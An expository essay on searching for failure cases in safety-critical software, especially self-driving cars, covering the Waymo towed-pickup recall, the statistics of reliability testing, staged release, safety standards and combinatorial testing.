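# Finding failure cases before deployment in safety-critical software, and why it gets harder as software grows more complicated

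## What counts as a failure case and how testers look for one

Safety-critical software is software whose malfunction can kill or injure people. It controls aircraft, shuts down nuclear reactors when a reading goes out of range and, increasingly, drives cars. Before release, developers look for situations in which it fails so that they can fix it. This work has several names, including testing, verification and safety validation, and it draws on software engineering, statistics and machine learning.

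In *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, an IBM Research paper on automated driving, Wachi (2019) claims that failure cases get harder to find as software grows more complicated. Useful ones, meaning those that help a developer improve the program, are said to be even harder to find where other agents, such as human drivers, share the environment. Wachi makes both claims in the abstract to motivate a method that trains simulated cars to make a driving program fail, and adds that developers must find "as many failure cases as possible" before deployment. How far the two claims hold depends a good deal on what counts as a failure case.

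### Faults, failures and failure cases

On December 11, 2023, in Phoenix, Arizona, a driverless Waymo car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The tow truck was driving straight down a middle turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a filing with the US road safety regulator, that its software could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle to the vehicle towing it. All 444 vehicles in the recall had the defect.

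The defect in the prediction software was a fault. The two collisions were failures because the system broke its specification, the statement of what it must always or never do. The failure case is the situation that led to the collisions, described exactly enough for someone to set it up again and get the same result. In Phoenix, the second car more or less reproduced the first collision by chance.

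Engineers' standard vocabulary distinguishes faults, errors and failures. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. The error in Phoenix was presumably a wrong path for the pickup, held in the car's memory. A fault that is causing no error is dormant, and many errors never affect the service. For example, a wrong path for a truck three lanes away harms nobody. Under these definitions, a system can also meet its specification exactly and still fail because the specification described the job badly.

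Software does not wear out. Littlewood, in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, calls it "pure design", so its unreliability always comes from design faults. A program that fails on some input will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. Failures in service are still irregular because, as Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will next occur. When Nick Tudor objected that the environment is random and the software is not, Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, agreed that the randomness comes from the environment.

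Some faults take far longer than others to cause a failure. Littlewood reproduces 1984 figures for nine IBM products. In each product, roughly a third of the faults were of a kind that would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. The kind that caused failures most often, about once every 19 months, made up at most about one percent of faults.

Some failures are hard to repeat, though. Littlewood notes that some software failures depend on conditions that are hard to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, give the example of a planner that generates candidate paths at random and picks the best. A tester who controls the random number generator may be able to reproduce a failure when testing that component alone, but in a complete robot, small differences in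 the starting conditions can make this practically impossible. For software of this kind, a failure case includes the random seed and the timing of events as well as the traffic.

### A cut-in, described exactly

An automated car is traveling at 30 meters per second (108 km/h) on a highway. A car in the next lane, moving at 20 meters per second, changes lanes into the space ahead of it. This maneuver, called a cut-in, is the running example.

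Suppose the automated car reacts in half a second and can then brake at 7 m/s², while the other car holds its speed and counts as blocking the lane from the moment it starts across. The automated car closes 5 meters before it brakes and about 7 more while it brakes to match the other car's speed (10² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 7.1), so it needs a gap of about 12 meters. Now suppose a faulty rule makes the program ignore a neighboring car until that car's center has crossed the lane line, which delays its reaction by another second and a half. The automated car closes a further 15 meters in that time and needs a gap of about 27 meters.

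The fault causes the crash only at distances between 12 and 27 meters. At shorter distances, no software could have prevented the collision by braking, and at longer ones, even the faulty program stops in time.

A disturbance is anything in the surroundings that a tester can vary, such as the gap, the second car's speed, how hard it brakes after moving over, and the error in the automated car's measurement of its position. A reasonable specification would be that the automated car never hits a vehicle that prompt braking would have missed. At the speeds given, a gap of 20 meters is then a failure case. A gap of 10 meters also leads to a collision, but it isn't a failure case because prompt braking would not have prevented it. Disturbances can also cause a failure in combination. A gap of 30 meters is harmless if the second car keeps a steady speed, but if it brakes at a moderate 3 m/s² from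 the start of the maneuver, a car running the faulty program hits it, while one that brakes promptly stops with about 8 meters to spare.

A scenario is a starting situation together with everything the surroundings do over time, and automotive engineers write scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is written in ordinary language, such as "a slower car cuts in." A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, such as a gap of 5 to 60 meters. A concrete scenario fixes a value for every quantity, so one logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones. According to *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018), only concrete scenarios convert directly into runnable tests. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a concrete scenario with criteria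 for passing and failing.

### The formal model

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) put all this into compact notation in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The system under test and the environment stay fixed while the tester varies the disturbances. The letter **x** stands for a whole sequence of disturbances, one for each time step of the encounter. The tester uses data or expert judgment to build a probability density *p*(**x**), which describes how likely each sequence is in real use. A simulator *f* takes **x** and returns the resulting trajectory *f*(**x**), which records where each car was at every moment. The specification ψ (psi) sorts trajectories into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A failure is any **x** for which *f*(**x**) violates ψ, written *f*(**x**) ∉ ψ.

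Specifications in this model usually require that some bad event never happens. In an example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. One recorded flight is enough to show that a system has broken such a rule. But however long a tester watches, they cannot show that a system has broken a requirement that something good eventually happens, because it might still happen later.

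The survey distinguishes three tasks:

| Task | Formally | In the cut-in example |
|---|---|---|
| Find any failure (falsification) | find an **x** with *f*(**x**) ∉ ψ | any gap between 12 and 27 meters |
| Find the most likely failure | among all such **x**, find the one with the largest *p*(**x**) | a gap just under 27 meters, if tight cut-ins are rarer than loose ones |
| Estimate the failure probability | P = E[1{*f*(**x**) ∉ ψ}], the share of encounters drawn from *p* that end in failure | the share of cut-ins with gaps between 12 and 27 meters |

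Falsification does not need *p*, but the other two tasks do, so their results are only as good as the tester's estimate of how often each disturbance occurs. The model is not specific to cars. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses it for ships, with the same three tasks.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the model to a real cut-in. The system under test was a commercial self-driving truck's software, running in a simulator. The disturbance was an error added, at each time step, to the truck's estimate of where the nearest vehicle was. For *p* they chose a bell curve that widens with distance, with a typical lengthwise error of about 2 meters at a range of 50 meters. They treat this curve as the worst performance that still meets the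 sensor's requirement, rather than measuring it on a sensor. A truck with a better sensor should then be at least as safe as the simulated one. This saves a lot of measuring, but a probability computed from such a *p* describes a sensor that only just meets its requirement, and the truck's actual sensor may be much more accurate.

Warner and colleagues specified that there should be no collisions. One of their two search methods produced nine in 300 simulated runs. They then calculated how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid each collision, and called it unavoidable if the required braking exceeded 7 m/s², the most the truck could manage. Four were unavoidable, and the other five were failures of the planner, the part of the software that chooses the truck's path. The same 300 runs therefore contain nine failures if every collision counts, but five if only avoidable ones do. Five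 may be an undercount, because the required braking depends on positions and speeds at a given moment. If the planner responded so late that braking at 7 m/s² could no longer prevent a collision, that collision could be classed as unavoidable.

### Black-box and white-box testing

White-box testing uses knowledge of the program's internals. In the earlier example, where the program disregards a car until its center crosses the line, a white-box tester can find that condition in the code and use the arithmetic above to work out which gaps are dangerous. A black-box tester supplies inputs and observes the outputs. If this tester tries gaps of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 meters, there is a collision at every gap up to 25. The collisions at 5 and 10 meters are unavoidable, so the failure cases are the runs at 15, 20 and 25. These runs don't show which line of code is at fault. A black-box tester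 who tried only 10, 30 and 50 meters would see one unavoidable collision and two safe stops, and would miss the fault.

Formal verification, a white-box method, reasons mathematically about a model of the program and can prove that no failure exists. To do this it must cover every possible execution, and Corso and colleagues note that it often has trouble with large problems. Black-box methods need only the ability to run the system. Proving the absence of failures with them might take an impossibly large or even infinite number of runs, so in practice testers use them to find failures quickly, and gain some confidence when they find none.

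Corso and colleagues use "black box" for any system whose workings are unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, so a company may own every line of its driving software and still test it as a black box. Size can make a neural network a black box. Engineers can verify some properties of a small network from its numerical weights, but one with millions or billions of weights is generally too big for that. Gray-box testing uses partial knowledge of a system's internals. Warner and colleagues tested the truck's planner strictly from outside, passing messages between it and their search program so that they did not have to modify the planner.

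### Fixing, retesting and the stages of development

A failure case lets a developer find the fault behind it. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes how, after the Phoenix collisions, the company traced the wrong prediction to the persistent mismatch in angle between the pickup and the tow truck. It then wrote a fix, tested it, and updated the fleet between December 20 and January 12. Developers repeat this cycle of finding, fixing and retesting many times before release. To retest, they rerun both the failure case and the scenarios that the old version passed.

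The second part matters because a fix can introduce a new fault. Suppose the developers of the faulty cut-in program make it brake as soon as a neighboring car drifts toward the line. The failure cases between 12 and 27 meters disappear, but the car now brakes hard whenever a neighboring driver wanders within a lane, and eventually another car hits it from behind. Littlewood observes that a bad fix can do unlimited damage to reliability, and that the record from before the fix provides no evidence about that damage. The cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free running since the last change, which, taken literally, resets the count to zero with every software update.

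Testing usually begins with the code itself. Developers run single functions on chosen inputs and check the results, which takes seconds. In simulation, they run the whole driving program against any disturbance they like without risk to anyone, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator is accurate. On a closed track, the brakes, tires and sensors are real and the other car may be a soft dummy, but a crew can stage only a limited number of cut-ins in a day. Finally, the car drives on public roads with a trained person ready to take over. The disturbances there come from traffic and occur at their true frequencies, which no tester knows exactly. Since the faults that are easiest to find tend to be found first, testers have to look for rarer failures in the later stages.

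Regulators have begun to write this sequence into law. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and must show that their virtual test tools are credible. Under California's rules, set out in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, and then with no one at the wheel to catch the software's mistakes, before starting commercial service. Each test phase must cover 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks.

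## Why failures should be found before release, and why testing cannot find them all

There are three reasons to find failures before release. First, a failure may be catastrophic, as Wachi points out, and nobody can undo a death. Second, every copy of a program has the same faults, whereas human drivers make mistakes individually. The two Waymo cars in Phoenix made the same mistake within minutes of each other. One update can repair a whole fleet, but only after someone has noticed the fault. Third, developers can look for faults in a simulator without harming anyone, and on a closed track with little risk. The risk is greater on public roads, where a safety driver may react too late.

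Wachi concludes from these premises that developers should find "as many failure cases as possible" and fix them. Others draw the stronger conclusion that developers must find every failure before they release the software. That conclusion only makes sense if developers can find every failure and tell when none are left.

### Trying every input

Very small programs can be tested on every possible input. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated setup at a British defense laboratory that ran 320 test cases per second on each processor core. A program whose output depends only on three 8-bit whole numbers and three yes/no flags has 2²⁷ possible inputs, about 134 million. A 32-core machine running at that speed could test them all in under four hours. Adding one more 8-bit number would multiply the number of inputs by 256 and increase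 the time to 39 days, and adding a second would increase it to 27 years. A single camera image contains millions of such numbers.

Bertolino and Strigini point out in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that testing can prove a program has no faults only if it is exhaustive. Larger programs can't be tested exhaustively, so their developers have to settle for a statistical claim that the program fails rarely enough.

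### How long a life test takes

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out at NASA what such a claim costs for software of the kind that flies an aircraft. They suppose that the program has the same small probability *p* of failing on each input. It then handles one input correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent inputs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A program that receives *K* inputs an hour for *t* hours receives *Kt* of them, so the probability of at least one failure is

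P(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*Ktp*)

The target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission. At ten inputs per second, a mission contains 360,000 inputs, so the probability of failure per input, *p*, must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

A system that just meets this target fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies at once shortens the expected wait for a failure to about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies shortens it to 114 years. One failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well, so a proper estimate takes even longer. Butler and Finelli found that extrapolating from how reliability improves during debugging does not shorten the wait enough to matter.

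Testing takes less time for software that rarely receives input. If a safety function receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to about 16 months. Flight control and driving software take in new data many times a second, so their testing can't be shortened this way.

Cheap computing weakens one part of the argument. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system, but a million simulated copies would log 10¹⁰ hours in about 14 months. Those hours count only if the simulator presents situations as often as they occur in real use. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, it must include every situation that breaks the program and arises even once in a few hundred million flights. Checking that by observation would take about as much real flying as the simulation was meant to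 save.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Running a program without failures is also evidence of its reliability. If the true failure probability per trial is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*). When *n* is 3/*p*, this is e⁻³, about 5 percent. So if a program completes 3/*p* trials without failing, either its failure probability is below *p* or something has happened that had at most a one-in-twenty chance. Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate both versions for industrial safety software. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a program meets Butler and Finelli's target, which amounts to 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, would take 3 × 10¹⁰ failure-free hours.

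*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applies the same reasoning to cars, with each mile as a trial. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet must drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

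That figure assumes a perfect record. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20 percent with 95 percent confidence, a company must observe about 96 deaths, because the relative random error shrinks only with the square root of the count: (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96. At the fatality rate of human drivers, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

In a mailing-list post, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, the safety engineer Peter Bishop (2016) argued that crashes are a better measure than deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from killing anyone. Using RAND's graph, he estimated that measuring crashes would require about a million miles, or one year's driving for 100 cars. His argument holds for ordinary crashes, but it applies to deaths only if an automated car's crashes are as survivable as a human driver's. A car that fails to see a pedestrian may not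 brake at all, in which case a low crash rate would hide a high death rate.

### What a clean record predicts

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini approached the limit from another direction. They asked how long a system that has never failed is likely to go on without failing. Suppose its failure rate per hour, λ, is unknown, and the tester begins with no reason to prefer any rate to another. After *t*₀ hours without failure, high rates have become less credible, each in proportion to e^(−λ*t*₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have lasted so long. Averaging over all the rates gives the probability of surviving a further *t* hours:

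*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the formula gives one half. As Littlewood summarizes it, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has a 50:50 chance of surviving another *t*₀ hours, so a year of flawless testing supports even odds of another flawless year. For a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over the next ten hours, the formula requires 10¹⁰ hours of testing without failure, the same number that Butler and Finelli reached.

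Developers have some evidence of a program's reliability before they test it. They know how they built it, have reviewed its design and may have proved parts of it correct. In the simplest version of the calculation, this prior evidence counts as hours already run. But to claim even odds of running a million hours without failure after a thousand-hour test, an engineer needs prior evidence worth 999,000 hours. Nearly all the confidence then comes from the prior evidence.

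Combining tests with other evidence works better when the reliability target is modest. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood recounts that experts combined evidence from the development process, tests and automated analysis of the code, and agreed that it supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands but not one in 10,000. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety found that the weaker claim was enough. Showing one in 10,000 with 99 percent confidence takes 46,000 failure-free demands, and testers ran a test of this kind on the Sizewell software after the plant was licensed.

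Conservative Bayesian inference uses prior evidence more carefully. The assessor commits only to a belief they can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a program has no dangerous faults and says nothing about how often it would fail if it had some. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another *t*₀ is then at least 97 percent, instead of 50. The difficulty is justifying the 90 percent. Littlewood considers claims of perfection unbelievable for complex systems and would reserve them for simple ones, such as the hard-wired system that backs up Sizewell B's software. If the software fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1 percent chance that the backup is imperfect, the two together fail on at most one demand in a million, provided that the software's failures are independent of whether the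 backup is imperfect. No feasible test could have shown that directly. A car has no equally simple backup, because it should brake hard for a stopped truck but not for a plastic bag when another car is close behind.

A third reply is the proven-in-use argument, which holds that the software has already run for years elsewhere without trouble. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a client who wants to use an operating system in a safety-critical product and has logs of about 10⁸ failure-free hours. Under the 3/*p* rule, those hours would be ample only if future inputs arrived with exactly the same probabilities as past ones. These probabilities are called the operational profile, and a small difference in them can matter. For example, some programs stop doing their normal job when an unusual combination of inputs switches them into a maintenance mode. If that combination never appeared in the old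 logs but occasionally occurs in the new product, the product will occasionally fail.

Unnoticed dependencies cause similar trouble. Ladkin and Littlewood report another case, in which a developer assured assessors that a program did not rely on GPS signals at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

These limits apply to what a developer can show before release, which is different from how well the software performs in use. Littlewood notes that the service records of recent airliners supported the safety claims made for them beforehand. Equally competent engineers built the Ariane 5 rocket, whose first flight ended in disaster. The evidence available before release can look much the same for a project that succeeds and one that fails.

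### Robotaxi mileage in late 2026

When Kalra and Paddock did their calculation, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, reported a total of more than 200 million in August in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In October the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, put the total above 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported a pace of 50 million miles a quarter, which is too slow to account for the increase, so the August figure was probably a round number well below the true total. Tesla announced 10 million miles on December 2, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that the company had not made clear whether this included miles with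 a supervisor.

Waymo has driven more than 275 million miles, but that alone does not meet Kalra and Paddock's test, which also requires that nobody die. Their human benchmark counts every road death, regardless of blame. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car was killed. With one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles. It would be reasonable to exclude that death because the Waymo did nothing wrong, but the human benchmark would then have to exclude blameless drivers too, which would lower it and raise the required mileage again.

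The miles also come from many versions of the software. Restarting the count from zero is probably too strict after an update that changes one rule about towed vehicles, and about right after one that replaces the planner. It is also unclear how much evidence miles driven in Phoenix provide about driving in a city with snow.

At 50 million miles a quarter, a single fleet could meet the various targets in very different times:

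| What the fleet must show, with 95 percent confidence | Miles | Time at 50 million miles a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No more reported crashes than human drivers (190 per 100 million miles) | 1.6 million, all crash-free | 3 days |
| No more reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | 3.9 million, all injury-free | 1 week |
| No more deaths (1.09 per 100 million) | 275 million, all death-free | 16 months |
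| Its fatality rate to within 20 percent, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 44 years |
| A lower fatality rate than humans, if the true rate is 10 percent lower | about 22 billion | about 110 years |

The last row uses Kalra and Paddock's test of statistical significance for a car that is 10 percent safer. A large safety advantage is far easier to detect than a small one, especially for events more common than deaths. Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Over hundreds of millions of miles, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison still depends on whether the human drivers faced similar roads and traffic.

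Almost all of this evidence arrived after release. Kalra (2016) expected this in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculating that ten thousand cars could drive 275 million miles in about six weeks and writing that "widespread deployment will be the true test." A developer who insisted on the strong conclusion before release would never have collected the miles needed to reach it.

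### The cost of waiting

Wachi's weaker conclusion, that developers should look for as many failure cases as possible, still holds after these calculations because it does not require finding them all. But it does not establish when to stop looking, and human drivers continue to cause fatal crashes during the search.

In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves try to count those deaths. In one scenario, Americans can buy automated cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The cars improve until they are about 90 percent safer in 2035, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about adoption, improvement and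 the safety of ordinary cars. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all of them, and in the near term in most of them.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve by driving on real roads. If a developer can learn almost as much from simulation, early release has less benefit. Kalra and Groves also assume that the early car is 10 percent safer, which would take about 22 billion miles to establish by Kalra's own earlier method. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell when a particular model has reached a given level of safety. A regulator following the advice in 2020 could have unknowingly approved a car that was 10 percent more dangerous.

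A crash by even a fairly safe car could cause a backlash that stops the whole industry, so Kalra thought the right threshold for release was "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, which develops automated vehicles, and said that he had no influence on the work.

The model is evidence against delaying release by 20 years. It gives no reason to skip another month of searching for failures, and certainly none to release software with a known failure case that the developer could fix. Developers should compare the deaths that another month of testing would prevent with those that a month's delay would allow. A team that finds a serious fault every week should keep testing. If it has spent several months finding only oddities that almost never arise in traffic, further delay may allow more deaths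 than testing prevents.

### Many failures found, little risk removed

Finding "as many failure cases as possible" is also the wrong goal if taken literally, because one fault can produce many failure cases. The faulty cut-in program described earlier has an avoidable crash at every gap between 12 and 27 meters. A tester who tries that range in 10-centimeter steps will collect about 150 failure cases, all caused by the same fault.

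The count can mislead even when every failure case reveals a different fault. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two styles of testing. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile. In debug testing, the tester uses experience and intuition about where programs tend to break to look for failures. The paper compares the programs that result after developers fix whatever the tests uncovered.

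Their unit of analysis is the failure region, a set of inputs that a single fix cures. Region *i* has a probability *qᵢ* of causing a failure on any one input in real use, and a probability *dᵢ* of showing itself on any one debug test. A region survives *T* tests with probability (1 − *dᵢ*)^*T*, and if it survives, it goes on contributing *qᵢ* to the program's failure probability. The expected failure probability after testing and repair is therefore

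E = Σ *qᵢ* (1 − *dᵢ*)^*T*

Operational testing is the special case in which each *dᵢ* equals *qᵢ*. Under the formula, finding regions with a large *q* improves safety the most. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare" in which a tester's methods are good at exposing regions with a tiny *q* but poor at exposing those with a large *q*, so testers keep finding failures and developers keep fixing them, but the program gets hardly any safer.

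One of their examples is a program with six failure regions. One region causes a failure on 1 percent of inputs in real use and each of the other five on 0.1 percent, so the program fails on 1.5 percent of inputs. The goal is to reduce this to 1 percent or less with six tests. A debug tester with excellent intuition is certain to find four of the small regions, but has only a 1 percent chance of finding the fifth and a 1 percent chance of finding the large one. Fixing either of those two as well would meet the goal, so this tester succeeds 2 percent of the time. An operational tester finds nothing 91 percent of the time but meets the goal 6 percent of the time, because six random inputs are more likely to hit the large region than the debug tester is.

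In the same example, debug testing leaves a lower average failure probability than operational testing, 1.09 percent against 1.44 percent. The better method therefore depends on whether the developer cares about the average or about reaching a threshold. Frankl and colleagues warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from the example's invented numbers.

Frankl and colleagues also explain why developers of safety-critical software cannot stop searching for failures. When the remaining failures are extremely rare in real use, random inputs from the operational profile will almost never trigger one, so only deliberate search might improve the program further. However, deliberate search cannot then show how good the program has become. This supports using methods like Wachi's to find faults, but not treating the number of failures found as a measure of safety. For driving, the weights should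 include harm, which Frankl and colleagues left out, as well as frequency. A fault that scrapes a bumper every week may matter less than one that kills a pedestrian every ten years. Wachi's conclusion then becomes that developers should reduce the expected harm from the remaining failures as far as is worth the further delay.

### Releasing in stages

If testing cannot find every failure and delaying release means more deaths, a developer can release the software gradually. A small fleet starts in a few neighborhoods, perhaps at low speeds and in good weather. The company watches it closely, fixes what goes wrong and expands as its driving record grows. Similarly, Kalra and Paddock recommend designing regulations from the outset to change with the technology.

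A staged release helps mainly by limiting how often a failure repeats. Suppose a hidden fault causes one failure per million miles, and each car drives 200 miles a day. A fleet of 100 cars will run into the fault after about 50 days on average. If the company keeps the cars on the road while it spends 30 days repairing the fleet, roughly as long as Waymo took after the Phoenix collisions, it should expect about 0.6 further failures. A fleet of 10,000 cars will run into the fault within a day on average and have about 60 further failures during the same repair period. Taking every car off the road immediately prevents the repeats in both cases, if the company recognizes the fault the first time.

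Littlewood and Strigini's formula can guide how fast a fleet expands. If nothing else is known about the fleet, doubling its total failure-free mileage in the next stage carries a 50 percent risk of a first failure during that stage. Adding only a tenth to the total carries a risk of 1 in 11. Early stages therefore have to be short, and they show very little by themselves. If a company completed one of California's 50,000-mile test phases without a failure, that would establish only that failures occur less than once in about 17,000 miles, whereas human drivers have a reported crash about once in 526,000 miles. Mileage requirements of this size catch software that is plainly unready, but they cannot show that a car is safe.

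Critics object that staged release uses the public to find failures the developer missed. Staging does not prevent the first of these failures. Passengers may have agreed to the risk, but pedestrians and other drivers have not, and the people hit now will not be the ones who benefit from the improved software later. Defenders reply that everyone on the road is already exposed to human drivers, who are worse than a good automated system. This reply works only if the system being released is at least about as safe as the drivers it replaces, and nobody can show before release that its death rate is low enough. The reply is much stronger if the company can already show low rates of crashes and injuries in supervised driving on the same roads with nearly the same software.

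Monitoring also has to detect every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood make this a condition for any statistical claim, but a car can fail without crashing. If it brakes two seconds late and the other driver swerves clear, nobody files a report, even though the same fault could kill someone on another day. A company that counts only collisions will expand its fleet based on a record that omits these failures.

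### What the standards require instead

Two safety standards set requirements that a developer can meet, rather than requiring that every failure be found. One of them, ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, as when a camera system misclassifies a white truck as sky. It divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and reduce the risk from them. They must also search for unknown ones, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

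To make that argument, the developer sets acceptance criteria, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm, and works out how much testing would show that the system meets them. After release, the developer has to keep monitoring for hazards that nobody anticipated. Under the standard, the developer largely chooses the acceptable level of risk and must justify it, by comparison with human drivers or in some other way. If a company states its testing target in miles, the 3/*p* rule still applies, so a criterion about deaths would again require hundreds of millions of miles of testing.

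The American standards organization UL first published UL 4600 in 2020 for vehicles and other machines that operate without human supervision. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls that the developer must either address or give a reason for setting aside, but it does not require a set number of test miles or any particular test. It also calls for an assessor who is independent of the development team.

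The standard also requires developers to choose measurements that would reveal a false claim in the safety case while the cars are in service. If the case claims that the car leaves enough room for cut-ins, the company might record how often the gap falls below the distance at which prompt braking still prevents a collision. A rise in that number reveals a problem with the argument before anyone is hurt, which partly answers the worry about near misses. But somebody must first have thought of cut-ins, and neither standard offers a way to measure a hazard that nobody has identified.

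## Why more complicated software hides its failures better

Wachi claims that failure cases get harder to find as software grows more complicated, and this could be true for several reasons. A complicated program can encounter more combinations of conditions, and its behavior may depend on events further back in time. It may also contain learned components, whose rules nobody wrote down. However, the faults that are easiest to trigger tend to be removed first in any program, and the difficulty of finding the remaining ones is easy to mistake for an effect of complexity.

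### Combinations of settings

A program with 20 on/off settings has 2²⁰ configurations, or 1,048,576, and each additional setting doubles the number. If a fault appeared in only one configuration, a tester picking at random would need about a million tries on average to find it. Most faults appear in more configurations than that. For example, a fault that occurs whenever one particular setting is on and another is off appears in a quarter of all configurations.

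For software with 20 on/off settings, eight well-chosen tests cover all four combinations of every pair of settings. In the first test, every setting is off. Each setting is on in four of the other seven tests, and no two settings are on in the same four. This is possible because there are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven. Any two settings are on together at least once, because four and four make more than seven, and each is on at least once without the other, because their sets of four differ. With 40 settings there are about 1.1 trillion configurations, but nine tests are enough to cover every pair.

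The number of conditions it takes to trigger a real failure therefore matters. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analyzed 329 error reports from a large system that NASA was building to manage scientific data, and compared them with earlier studies of other software. In recalled medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97 percent of the flaws, and the most complex failure took four conditions to trigger. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of failures. None of the failures they could classify required more than six conditions.

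If no failure needs more than *n* conditions, testing every combination of *n* values is as good as testing everything. A device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations, and the 32-core machine described earlier would need about 310 million years to try them all. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of four values, which the machine could run in two seconds. By the same rule, covering combinations of six would take a few million tests. The machine could run those in minutes for a small program, but if each test is a 30-second simulated drive, two million tests would take one computer almost two years at normal speed.

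Kuhn and colleagues limit this conclusion to inputs with few distinct values. For inputs with many values, such as a distance or a speed, the tester has to divide the range into classes and assume that the program treats all values in a class alike. If a tester of the faulty cut-in program puts every gap from 5 to 30 meters into one class and tests only 29 meters, they will miss the fault between 12 and 27 meters.

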